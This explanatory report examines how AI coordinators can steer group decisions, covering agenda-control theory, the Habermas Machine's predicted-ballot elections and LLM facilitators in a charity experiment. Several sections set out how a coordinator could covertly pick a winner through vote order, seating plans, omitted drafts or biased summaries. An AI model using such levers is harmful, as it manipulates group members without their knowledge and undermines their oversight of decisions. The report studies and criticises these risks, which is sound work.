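# Risks when AI systems allocate human attention and roles in large collaborations

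## What an AI coordinator does and how it can steer a group

An AI coordinator decides or suggests what the members of a group see, whom they deal with, what they do, or how to combine their views. Governments use such systems to sort replies to public consultations. Companies use them to run meetings and assign jobs, and researchers have built some that help people with opposing views agree on a text. The members still do the talking, voting and work themselves, but a coordinator's choices about order, grouping and emphasis can change what the group does, even if it gives no instructions and reports everyone's views accurately.

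In 2025 California asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks, 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments on an online platform, Engaged California. Most were frontline staff below the managerial level, according to *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (California Office of Data and Innovation, 2026). The office, which runs the platform, planned to count the employees' proposals and publish the most popular ones. Its staff instructed a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces and interprets language, to extract a problem and a solution from each comment. The results were too hard to count because people had written long answers that included several ideas, background and office acronyms. So the staff dropped the ranking and gave readers an overview of the comments by theme instead, as the office's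 *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* recounts. Researchers sorted a random sample by hand to draw up 10 themes and 65 subthemes, and the model then labelled the remaining comments.

A department head who opens a ranked list of solutions will probably start somewhere different from one who opens a map of themes, even though no employee was misquoted. The employees who wrote the comments did not choose which format the department head would see.

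In this exercise the model was the coordinator and the Office of Data and Innovation was its operator, meaning the organisation that runs a coordinator and sets its instructions. A coordinator's objective is the quantity its builders designed or trained it to increase, such as agreement, speed or profit. A coordinator steers a group when it changes what the group decides or does in a way the members did not ask for. Steering can be unintentional, so a labelling error that sends money to the wrong programme counts as much as a rigged agenda. A coordinator is neutral if it does not steer the group relative to a stated baseline.

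The word "coordination" can hide conflicts between people's goals. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) adopt Malone and Crowston's older definition of coordination as managing the dependencies between activities that serve a goal. They point out that this definition sets aside the separate goals of the people involved. That does little harm for a relay team, whose members share a goal. But the members of a consultation or a budget meeting want different things, and an arrangement that suits some will disadvantage others.

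### The levers

A coordinator can act on a group at six points.

- Who is heard. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a system through which members in the minority can pass their dissent to the group.
- What the group considers, and in what order. In the project behind Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, participants voted on propositions that an AI system had generated from their conversations.
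- How the coordinator summarises views. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to run consultations, argued in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that every act of compression settles what an institution gets to know.
- Who meets whom. Software that splits a thousand participants into tables of eight determines whether an opponent of a plan ever talks to a supporter.
- Who gets which task. A matching algorithm of the kind that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe takes in tasks, workers, skills and constraints and returns the assignment with the highest total value. The skill scores may themselves be an AI system's predictions.
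- When discussion stops. In one set of tests in *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), an LLM coordinating a team of AI agents, with no people in it, ended the discussion after 1.1 to 1.4 rounds on average when it read agreeing answers. The team's accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of a simple opening vote.

A single product can steer a group in several of these ways. Microsoft's Facilitator, an agent for Teams meetings, looks for an agenda, asks participants to set goals if it finds none, and shows a timer for each topic. It also writes notes, sums up decisions and open questions, records follow-up tasks, and alerts absent colleagues whose names keep coming up. People in the meeting supply the agenda and can correct the notes, which limits what the agent can do by itself, but only organisers and presenters can switch it off. Groups are glad to hand over this clerical work,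 but people who missed the meeting won't see any remarks left out of the notes.

A facilitator is a coordinator that takes part in a live discussion by summarising, asking questions or prompting people to speak. A group statement is a text that represents a group's shared position. Bridging means ranking content by its approval among people who usually disagree. Task routing means deciding whom to offer each piece of work. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or pay for work as a manager would. European Union law now regulates this practice on work platforms.

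### How the order of votes can decide the result

Theorists have long studied the effect of order, and it can be shown mathematically. Suppose 900 people must choose among three projects, X, Y and Z. Three hundred rank them X, Y, Z from best to worst, another 300 rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 300 rank them Z, X, Y. In head-to-head votes, X beats Y by 600 to 300, and Y beats Z by the same margin. Yet Z beats X, also by 600 to 300.

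The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each member's preferences are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates his paradox with the same three rankings. A coordinator could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining project in the second.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
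|---|---|---|---|
| Y against Z | Y, 600 to 300 | Y against X | X, 600 to 300 |
| X against Z | Z, 600 to 300 | Z against Y | Y, 600 to 300 |
| X against Y | X, 600 to 300 | X against Z | Z, 600 to 300 |

The coordinator can make any of the three projects win while counting every ballot correctly. It only has to keep its preferred project out of the voting until the one rival that would beat it has been eliminated.

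Members who foresee this can stop a particular order from working. In the top row's order, the bloc that ranks Y first and X last knows that Y will lose to X in the final, so it does better to vote for Z at the start, and Z then beats X. But a coordinator that expects this can switch orders. If every bloc thinks ahead, opening with X against Z makes X win. With three projects in a circle, foresight changes which order works, but the coordinator can still choose the winner.

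Three options are a simplified case. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) examines decisions with two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. It shows that a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other unless some option beats or ties every other, which almost never happens in such cases. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to a much wider class of preferences. The chain can even end at an option that leaves members worse off than another available option would, and no member better off.

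*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the strong assumptions on which this result depends. Whoever sets the agenda must know everyone's preferences. Members must vote sincerely in each round and distinguish between options they like almost equally. The setter must be free to choose the order of the options and to add as many as the plan requires, however far apart they lie. Real procedures break some of these conditions. Anglo-American parliamentary practice normally brings in the status quo last, so another option can win only if it would beat the status quo directly. If X is the status quo in the example above, Y cannot win.

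Feld and colleagues also found that voting tends to pull outcomes toward the centre. They placed each member's ideal outcome as a point on a plane and drew every line that leaves no more than half of the points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all these lines. The smaller it is, the more votes it takes to move the outcome away from the centre, and the number soon becomes impractical. Agenda control in an ordinary meeting is therefore much weaker than the theorem alone suggests.

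If members differ only along one line, such as the size of a budget, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle position beats every rival and the order of votes stops mattering. The choice of what to propose still matters. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled a setter who makes the only proposal, where the status quo stands if voters reject it. Suppose the status quo is zero spending, and the middle voter wants to spend 100 and minds overshooting as much as undershooting. That voter will accept 190 rather than nothing.

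An AI coordinator would more easily meet the assumption that the agenda setter knows how members rank the options. A human chair has to guess the rankings of several hundred people, while a system that has read all their comments can estimate them and try out many possible agendas before the meeting. This is an inference from the theory, since the classic work on agenda control was about human setters.

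### Where steering comes from

A coordinator may steer a group because of its operator's instructions, the objective it pursues, or an unintended bias in the model.

Instructions are the easiest of these to picture because operators of LLMs write them in ordinary language. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a system that discusses a policy with participants. The system must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's stance, try to make the person less extreme, or apply emotional pressure. These rules are sensible, but they are only a few lines of text. An operator who preferred moderate outcomes could delete the rule against making people less extreme, and participants would still see the same chat window.

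A coordinator's objective can steer a group even without such an instruction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses companies that use AI systems for strategic planning. These systems typically optimise for revenue growth, cost reduction or market share because these are easy to measure. A company that keeps adopting their recommendations can drift away from what it values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how often groups lose control this way, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to discussion too. A coordinator that scores draft texts by how many people are willing to sign them will tend to select vague ones. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, similarly worry that because people may prefer validation to challenge, a system that maximises user satisfaction will make deliberation worse.

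Bias in the model is harder to predict. Enríquez and colleagues review research in which LLMs expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and in which LLM summaries under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the input. In the Californian exercise, the model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not classify. This error serves nobody's interest, but it would make rare topics look more popular than they were. Ten such errors would raise the count for a subtheme with 20 genuine comments by half, and for one with 500 by only 2 per cent. The California Office of Data and Innovation caught the problem by comparing the model's labels with its researchers' and checking random samples. Staff then reworded the instructions and labelled the last odd cases by hand.

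The remedy depends on the source. Anyone with access to the instructions can read them, and the Californian office keeps its own under version control so that others can audit them later. An audit is a test of a coordinator by someone other than its operator, using its outputs, data or code. An objective may be set in a training process or a commercial contract that outsiders never see. Even the operator may not know about a model's bias, so its good faith is not evidence that the model is unbiased, and somebody has to test the outputs.

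### Human chairs and AI coordinators

Human chairs and managers have always been able to steer groups in these ways, and some have done so deliberately. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft in one meeting, by majority vote, from a few hundred combinations. Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that it appears possible, in some range of circumstances, to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though they could not yet say how wide that range was.

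Groups do not necessarily punish a chair who orders votes to their own advantage. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of proposals, some with a chair who set the order. Chairs chose orders that favoured themselves, but the other members retaliated only weakly because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

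Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 participants, as Enríquez and colleagues note, but AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, more than any human facilitator could, according to *Habermolt* (2026). Each further participant adds computing time rather than staff time. A sceptic could read all 2,477 Californian comments in a week and check the themes against them. One person could not do this with a few hundred thousand comments, and most people will know the discussion only through its summary.

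One system can also serve many groups. The Californian platform has hosted residents hit by the Los Angeles wildfires and state employees, and a third exercise, on AI and work, is open to the whole state, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. If a thousand committees each have their own chair, some chairs will lean toward the cheaper option and others toward the more expensive one, and much of this cancels out across the committees. A single model with a slight bias pushes all thousand in the same direction, and whoever sets its instructions can influence them all. One advantage is that a tester can run the same model on the same comments repeatedly with one detail changed, which no one can do with a human chair.

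People may also see an AI coordinator as impartial because it has no seat on the committee and no career to protect. The evidence is mixed. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues cite, participants judged a chatbot that agreed with them to be unbiased and one that disagreed to be biased, although the two leaned equally far in opposite directions. The student teams in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) were more wary. They liked the idea of an AI that organised their views, but some questioned its standing once it began advising or challenging them, and one pointed out that it could not take responsibility for its suggestions. If this holds more widely, people are less guarded when a coordinator sorts, schedules or summarises than when it gives an opinion, so it could do a good deal of steering through those routine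 tasks.

### Neutral compared with what

One can judge an AI coordinator against at least three baselines: what the group would have done without a coordinator, what a competent human would have done in the same role, and equal treatment of members, regardless of what the alternative would have been.

Different standards for judging whether a coordinator steers a group can lead to different conclusions, even in a small meeting. Suppose ten people have an hour, and two of them usually do most of the talking. An AI facilitator gives everyone six minutes, and the group reaches a different decision from the one it would have reached unaided. The facilitator has steered the group compared with having no coordinator. But a trained human moderator might well have divided the time the same way, so the facilitator looks neutral by that comparison. It also passes the test of equal treatment, which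 the unaided meeting would have failed. Equal treatment is itself ambiguous, however. If eight of the ten support a plan and two oppose it, equal time for each member gives the opponents 12 minutes, while equal time for each side gives them 30.

The first baseline can't be applied to the three-bloc vote. Somebody has to pick the order, so there is no result that the group would have reached by itself. Equal treatment of members doesn't determine the order either, since all three orders give everyone one vote in each round. The coordinator could draw the order by lot, which would give each project a one-in-three chance, but that uses another baseline, fairness between projects.

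Real systems raise the same difficulty. The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that drafts group statements from members' written opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it outperformed human mediators at helping people find common ground, though it did not treat all members equally throughout. It first weighed majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gave the minority more than its share after members critiqued the drafts. The groups were also less divided afterward, but whether that counts as steering depends on what they would have done without the machine.

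## The Habermas Machine: an AI that writes a group's shared statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied the legitimacy of democratic decisions to free public argument. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the machine with 5,734 participants. Much later work on AI-written group statements builds on or disputes these results. Group members write to the machine instead of talking to each other, and it returns drafts to all of them, so it controls both the summary of their views and the range of compromises they can consider.

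### How the machine drafts and selects a statement

A session starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Up to five members each rate how much they agree and write a short private statement of their opinion.

An LLM called the generative model uses the question and all the opinions to write a set of candidate statements with different wordings and compromises. According to the online explainer *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the study's supplementary material, it writes 16. The developers trained the model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality.

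A second and much smaller LLM, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. Its input is the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and its output is a score. If statement A scores a for a given member and statement B scores b, the estimated probability that this member prefers A to B is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It gives statement A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to statement B when their scores are equal, and about 73 per cent when A's score is one point higher. To train the reward model, the developers had participants rank four statements at a time and adjusted the model until its scores fitted those rankings as well as possible.

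In use, the machine turns the scores into one predicted ranking per member and ignores how far apart the scores are. A member with an estimated 51 per cent chance of preferring A counts as much towards A as a member with a 99 per cent chance.

The last component, aggregation, combines the members' rankings into a single result. The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that takes account of every head-to-head contest at once. If the three earlier blocs that ranked projects X, Y and Z in a circle number 400, 200 and 300 instead of 300 each, X beats Y by 700 to 200, Y beats Z by 600 to 300, and Z beats X by 500 to 400. The Schulze method rates each chain of victories by the winner's votes in its weakest victory. X reaches Z through Y with a strength of 600, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of only 500, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, by 700 to 500, and wins overall.

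Nobody has to choose an order of votes, so the operator loses the agenda control that decided the original example. If the blocs are equal, the result is a three-way tie and the operator needs a tie-break. The explainer gives two other reasons for the choice. The method resists strategic voting, and adding a near-copy of a candidate does not change which idea wins. The second property is useful when one model writes 16 drafts on the same subject. If only first choices counted, three almost identical drafts could split their supporters and lose to a less popular draft.

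So far the machine has picked one statement by a simulated election with predicted ballots, and no member has voted. It repeats the procedure until it has four statements, so by the explainer's figures it writes 64 drafts and shows the group four. The members then rank these four themselves, the Schulze method picks the winner, and everyone writes a critique of it. The generative model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning text to draft revised statements, and the members rank a new selection. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one, and rate their agreement with the original question again. Each question takes about 15 minutes, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the developers' later account of the system.

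### One wrong prediction and one missing draft

Suppose a town asks five residents whether to close its high street to cars. For simplicity, the generative model writes only two candidate statements. One is for closing the street at weekends, and the other is for keeping it open and widening the pavements. Ana, Ben and Chloe would prefer the weekend closure, while Dev and Ed would prefer the wider pavements. But Chloe runs a shop and has written mostly about deliveries, and the reward model wrongly predicts that she would prefer the wider pavements.

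| Member | Real preference between the two drafts | Predicted preference | Real preference if a trial closure were also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Weekend closure | Weekend closure | Trial over pavements |
| Ben | Weekend closure | Weekend closure | Trial over pavements |
| Chloe | Weekend closure | Wider pavements | Trial over pavements |
| Dev | Wider pavements | Wider pavements | Trial over pavements |
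| Ed | Wider pavements | Wider pavements | Pavements over trial |
| Result | Closure wins 3–2 | Closure loses 2–3 | Trial beats pavements 4–1 |

One error on one ballot reverses the result. If the machine returns only its winner, the residents receive a sensible text about pavements, and three of them never learn that they would have preferred another draft. The experiments gave some protection, since members ranked four statements themselves and another run might have put the weekend closure on that ballot. This protection is weaker than it looks because the model works from the same opinion in every run, so it may well misjudge Chloe every time.

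The last column is for a statement the model never wrote, which would have proposed a six-month trial closure with deliveries allowed until ten in the morning. Four of the five residents would have preferred it to the winner. Nobody voted it down, and no low score or discarded draft shows that it was possible. The residents can still recover it if one of them thinks of it. For example, Dev might say in his critique that he could live with a trial, and the revised drafts could then include one.

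An auditor with access to the logs could discover the wrong prediction by asking Chloe to rank the two drafts. The logs wouldn't help the auditor find the trial closure, which would require producing new candidates, by running the model again or asking people to write some, and then testing whether the members preferred any of them to the winner.

Both problems are plausible. In the 2024 study, the developers prevented exact duplicates among the candidate statements but took no other special steps to make them diverse or representative. They also warn that LLMs may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If so, the errors would fall more often on some members, whose predicted votes would repeatedly fail to reflect their preferences.

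### What the experiments found

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56 per cent preferred the AI statements. The human mediators were amateurs from the same pool as the participants and received no training from the researchers, so we cannot tell from this result how the machine compares with a professional facilitator. The machine was faster, taking seconds to do what took people several minutes.

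The fall in division within groups is more relevant to steering. According to the explainer, members' views converged about as much with a human mediator as with the machine, but not when participants only saw each other's opinions. So the machine changed what people thought compared with that unmediated exchange, but made little difference compared with a human mediator. Neither comparison covers five people arguing around a table, which is probably what most groups would do otherwise.

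People who join an exercise in finding common ground have, in a sense, asked to be brought closer to each other, but not to be moved toward a particular side. When Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sample representative of the UK population, separate groups discussing the same topic sometimes shifted in the same direction. Better arguments on one side could explain this, but so could a slight bias in the model, since the same one wrote for every group. The researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' views. Participants also reported almost no unwanted pressure, although people may not notice every influence on them. The shifts were small, and Tessler told an audience at Northeastern University that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

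The team also ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to measure how much each contributes. The simulated election, in which the machine votes on the members' behalf, did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed, so choosing among the drafts mattered more than writing them well.

The quality of those votes depends on the training data. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task. Both models are old now, and a current one might do better. But the reward model did better because it was trained on rankings by real people, and the developers trained the system on a convenience sample of 2,110 UK participants in which over-65s were under-represented. The system's performance held up in the representative sample, which is reassuring about the average but doesn't show how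 well the reward model predicts older people's rankings.

To see whose views a statement reflected, the researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They found the direction that separates, for example, "Voting should be compulsory" from "Voting should not be compulsory", and could then locate opinions and group statements along it. If four members were at +1 and one at −1, a statement that weighted all five equally would be at 0.6. A statement at 0.2 would give the lone dissenter 40 per cent of the weight rather than 20 per cent.

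In this kind of analysis, the minority's weight rose above its share after the critiques. This may be because people who dislike a draft tend to have more to write about it. A good human mediator would also spend more time on the people who were still unhappy. At the Northeastern event, Bakker and Tessler raised the opposite danger, that a system like theirs could favour majority opinions and that this would be hard to detect if its ranking steps were not fully transparent.

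Embeddings also miss compromises that are neither for nor against. The explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the machine proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five ended up opposed to fines for people who don't vote, while the fifth still disagreed and had stopped contributing by the critique stage. A skilled mediator might have offered the same compromise, and the members were free to reject it. But anyone reading the final text would assume that the idea came from the group. An auditor can check whether it did fairly easily, by comparing each proposal in a statement with what the members originally wrote.

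### Whose interests endorsement serves

The machine selects the statement that its reward model predicts members would rank most highly. This serves members who want a text they can agree on and organisers who need something to publish. But when a group is badly split, a record of the split may serve members better, even if the organisers would benefit more from a paragraph that smooths over the disagreement.

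Endorsement does not measure whether a statement is true. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes an example system card for the machine, a short description of how it works and what it is for. According to the card, the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If all five residents believed that a bypass would cost half its real price, the machine would write a statement based on that figure and they would endorse it. The objective also leaves out everyone outside the group, such as the bus passengers whose route a street closure would change.

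The pull toward vague texts worries the developers too. Their small groups got informative statements, but they warn that large groups might not.

Even within the group, there is more than one way to measure endorsement. Suppose the five members' predicted agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 for statement A, and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 for statement B. A utilitarian rule, which maximises the average score, selects A by 5.8 to 4.8. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the least satisfied member's score and selects B by 4 to 1. A vote by rankings selects A, which four of the five members prefer.

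In 2022, the developers tried rules like the first two in a predecessor of the machine. They now point out that adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it can reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't show that the fifth member finds A almost intolerable.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds Google's interest to the list. He argues that publicising a socially beneficial use of AI makes the technology more appealing and could weaken demands for regulation, which would suit the company. This is an interpretation of why Google might support such research, not a reason to expect one statement to win over another. More practically, he points out that only the design team had run the machine, in its own experiments, so outsiders had to judge it from what the team published. The team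 did release the questions and data from the study.

### Trust in a machine that seems objective

In May 2025 *Science* published a letter about the study from Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggested that participants' trust in the machine might come from misunderstanding its design choices, such as the ranking method or how the developers tuned the models. They called for research into how such perceptions affect outcomes. In the high street example, if Chloe thinks that the machine has simply calculated what the group wants, she has little reason to ask how it counted her view.

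People do not always see machines as impartial. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which participants discussed such beliefs with an LLM labeled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label rated the intervention about half a standard deviation less neutral than those who saw the human label. Within the AI-label group, people with more faith in the objectivity of machines tended to see the intervention as more neutral, and also changed their beliefs more. These were one-to-one conversations, but if the pattern carries over to mediation, one member of a group could see a shared statement as impartial while another distrusts it, and the trusting member would be easier to steer.

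The developers first presented their later account in April 2025, before the critics' letter came out, so it was not written as a reply. But several of its proposals are relevant to the objections. The most relevant here is to show members their predicted preferences during the session and let them correct mistakes. Chloe would learn that the machine was predicting her preferences and had counted her as a supporter of wider pavements. Her correction would restore the 3–2 win for the weekend closure.

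Checking the predictions would take a lot of reading. With 16 candidates, a member who checked them all would in effect be filling in the whole ballot, and the group would no longer need a simulated election. *Habermolt*, a project that delegates deliberation to AI representatives, starts from this limit on human attention. The developers suggest asking members for more information when the model is very uncertain about their preferences. That would save time but miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. Members could also "correct" an accurate prediction for tactical reasons, and the developers accept that the machine relies on people giving their opinions sincerely. Displaying predicted rankings would not reveal the trial closure, because the machine never drafted it.

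### Agreement as the required result

Palomo Hernández objects to the goal itself, because the procedure always ends with a statement and a group cannot finish by concluding that its positions are irreconcilable. He thinks this misreads Habermas, who asks people to enter a discussion open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and who leaves every outcome open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a similar argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

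He also criticises how the experiments set the agenda. An LLM generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. As he acknowledges, this was not really part of the machine, and a group could bring its own question. His complaint that the system follows a utilitarian idea of fairness fits the 2022 predecessor better than the ranked election that replaced it. His objection to a compulsory result applies to both versions.

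One possible answer is to make the voting rule adjustable. The developers describe it as a transparent lever that could, for instance, amplify minority voices. In the example above, that could change the winner from A to B. Anyone who knows the rule and has the rankings can recompute the result, which makes this part of the machine unusually easy to audit. But the operator controls the rule, and members need to know how it is set. A more basic problem is that every rule of this kind picks a winner from the available drafts. Changing the weights can change what the group supposedly agrees on, but no setting can show that the group doesn't agree.

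The developers answer this better with their broad definition of common ground, which includes statements that record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. They also treat the machine's output as a proposal that people can reject. An LLM can write a text that sets out a disagreement, but the simulated election would select it only if the reward model predicted that members would like it more than a text that smoothed the disagreement over.

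A simpler fix would be to add "no shared statement" as an option on the members' own ballot, or to require four of the five members to approve a text before the organisers publish it as the group's. The organisers could also print the vote alongside the text, so that readers would know whether "we believe" meant all five members or only three.

### The missing argument between members

Palomo Hernández notes that participants write twice and evaluate drafts twice, always alone. They don't have to answer each other's objections and have no chance to persuade each other. Because participants exchange no arguments, he argues, any changes of mind come from a text that the machine chose by calculating what people would find acceptable.

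The experiments partly support him. Participants moved closer together after working with a mediator's synthesis, but not after seeing other people's opinions. However, the synthesis was made from the members' opinions and may have included some of their reasons, so participants may have changed their minds for good reasons they read in it. They may also have been responding to the sight of a text that represented the whole group. The reported results do not separate these explanations.

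Tessler has conceded part of the point. When a member of the Northeastern audience asked whether the system produced deliberation in Habermas's sense, he called the approach "minimally deliberative", The GovLab reports. The developers argue that privacy may make people more candid, because the others cannot judge them. They acknowledge that it sacrifices some of the trust and empathy that face-to-face discussion can build, and that a policy may be hard to put into practice without that trust. This may be a reasonable trade for a committee that only needs to agree on the wording of a document, but it is much worse for neighbours in a long-running dispute, who will have to go on living next to each other.

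A different procedure can let participants argue with each other. *Beyond Moderation* describes "Dynamic Deliberation", in which participants discuss an issue online and vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds. Participants preferred these conversations, which were also more nuanced, and the effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. So the lack of argument comes from the 2024 procedure, not from AI-written statements in general. However, the AI in this design also suggests what to discuss in the next round, which gives it an influence over the agenda that the Habermas Machine lacked. Live facilitation also brings its own steering risks.

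### Combining many small groups

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism beyond the individual session. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, they argue that treating technology as the solution to democracy's problems reinforces depoliticisation (handling a conflict as though it were a technical problem) and disintermediation (bypassing the organisations, such as parties and trade unions, that normally stand between citizens and the state). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly objects that deliberative approaches tend to assume away the competition for power between organised factions. For example, a landlords' association and a tenants' union may understand each other well and still want different rents.

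These objections become more serious as the groups grow, and the developers hope to include far more people through hierarchical aggregation. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find a common statement for each table. It would then group the tables into ten clusters of ten and look for agreement among the tables in each cluster. A final round would combine the ten cluster statements into one.

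This would produce 111 statements, which one person could read in a day or two. A resident would need to read only three of them to follow a concern from the table to the final text. The developers contrast this with feeding a thousand opinions into a model at once, which already makes it hard to tell whether the resulting statement reflects opinions anybody held. The intermediate statements would also help people notice if a minority view had disappeared.

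The seating plan would strongly affect the final statement. In the worst case, where every stage followed its majority, six residents could decide a table's statement, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final one, so 216 well-placed residents out of 1,000 could overrule the other 784. The machine gives minorities some weight, so the effect should be smaller, but an operator who chose the seats could still influence the outcome without changing the model or the voting rule. Drawing the seats by lot, in public, would remove most of that power.

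A random draw creates a different problem for minorities. If 200 of the residents share a concern, an even spread puts two of them at each table, and each table's statement might mention the concern only in a closing sentence. The ten statements in a cluster would look much alike, and a point that is minor in all of them could easily disappear from the next draft. If the same 200 people sat together, they would fill 20 tables and produce 20 statements about little else. Letting existing organisations form their own tables would partly answer Oleart and Palomo Hernández's objection, but it would also reward groups that are already well organised.

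The developers present hierarchical aggregation as promising but still in need of testing in real settings. One open problem is who would vote at the upper levels. The reward model learned to predict, from one person's opinion, how that person would rank statements, but a table of ten has no single opinion, only a text that the machine has already written for it. The second level would therefore treat errors from the first as the residents' own views. Unless residents can also rank and criticise the cluster drafts, they could see where their concern was dropped but could not restore it.

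## AI facilitators in live discussion: the charity allocation experiments

An AI facilitator in a live conversation has to choose when to write as well as what to write, and the members react within seconds. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, sent its drafts to people working alone. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested facilitators in group chats. Across two studies, 879 participants in groups of three divided $7,200 in real money among nine charities. The facilitators did not bring the groups significantly closer to agreement, but one charity received a smaller share when a facilitator was present, and participants preferred the facilitated discussions.

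### Three charities, five minutes

Each group met for three rounds of text chat, in which members used animal names such as Badger and Gorilla. Each round covered a different three of the nine charities. Members first divided a budget among the three charities privately, then chatted for up to five minutes, then divided the budget again. The average of their final divisions counted as the group's decision.

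Study 1, with 204 participants, compared three small, fast models from 2025 as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each received the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and move toward an exact split. The study had no comparison group without a facilitator.

Study 2, with 675 participants, used Gemini throughout and varied its instructions. Every group had one round with no facilitator, one with a summariser and one with a troubleshooter, in random order. The summariser recapped members' views and pointed out common themes, but was told not to suggest figures or take sides. The troubleshooter, which the researchers call principles-based, wrote only when it detected one of six problems, such as a silent member or an agreement that nobody had justified.

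### A score that rewards agreement

To measure consensus, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic compares how far members differ on the same charity with how far any two of the group's nine figures differ:

α = 1 − (average squared gap between members' figures for the same charity) / (average squared gap between any two of the nine figures)

They then converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

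score = (300α + 100) / 4, counting anything below 0 as 0

Suppose the members split the money 60/20/20, 50/25/25 and 40/30/30 among three charities. The squared difference between two amounts averages 100 when both are for the same charity and 387.5 across all pairs, so α is 0.74 and the score is 81. Identical splits normally score 100.

The score also determined how much each group's decision counted in the payout, so a group that scored 90 had twice the weight of one that scored 45. If the first group gave a charity 60 per cent and the second gave it 30 per cent, the charity would get 50 per cent of their combined money, compared with 45 per cent under equal weighting. Parisi and colleagues explained this incentive to participants, so a lone dissenter had a reason to give way even without a facilitator.

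The formula can give a low score to groups whose members nearly agree on equal shares. Three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 differ by at most one point on any charity, but they score 0 because the differences between charities are just as small. Members who choose 100/0/0, 80/20/0 and 80/0/20 differ by up to 20 points and score 94. Facilitation also made little difference on measures without this flaw, such as the fall in the standard deviation of members' allocations.

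### Agreement unchanged, one charity worse off

| Study 2, average per discussion | No facilitator | Summariser | Troubleshooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus score after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
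| Words from members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in turns (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Discussion raised consensus by about the same amount in all three conditions. The groups started with only moderate agreement, but at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a perfect score, which left facilitators little room to improve the result. The task was too easy to show whether facilitators help groups that are stuck.

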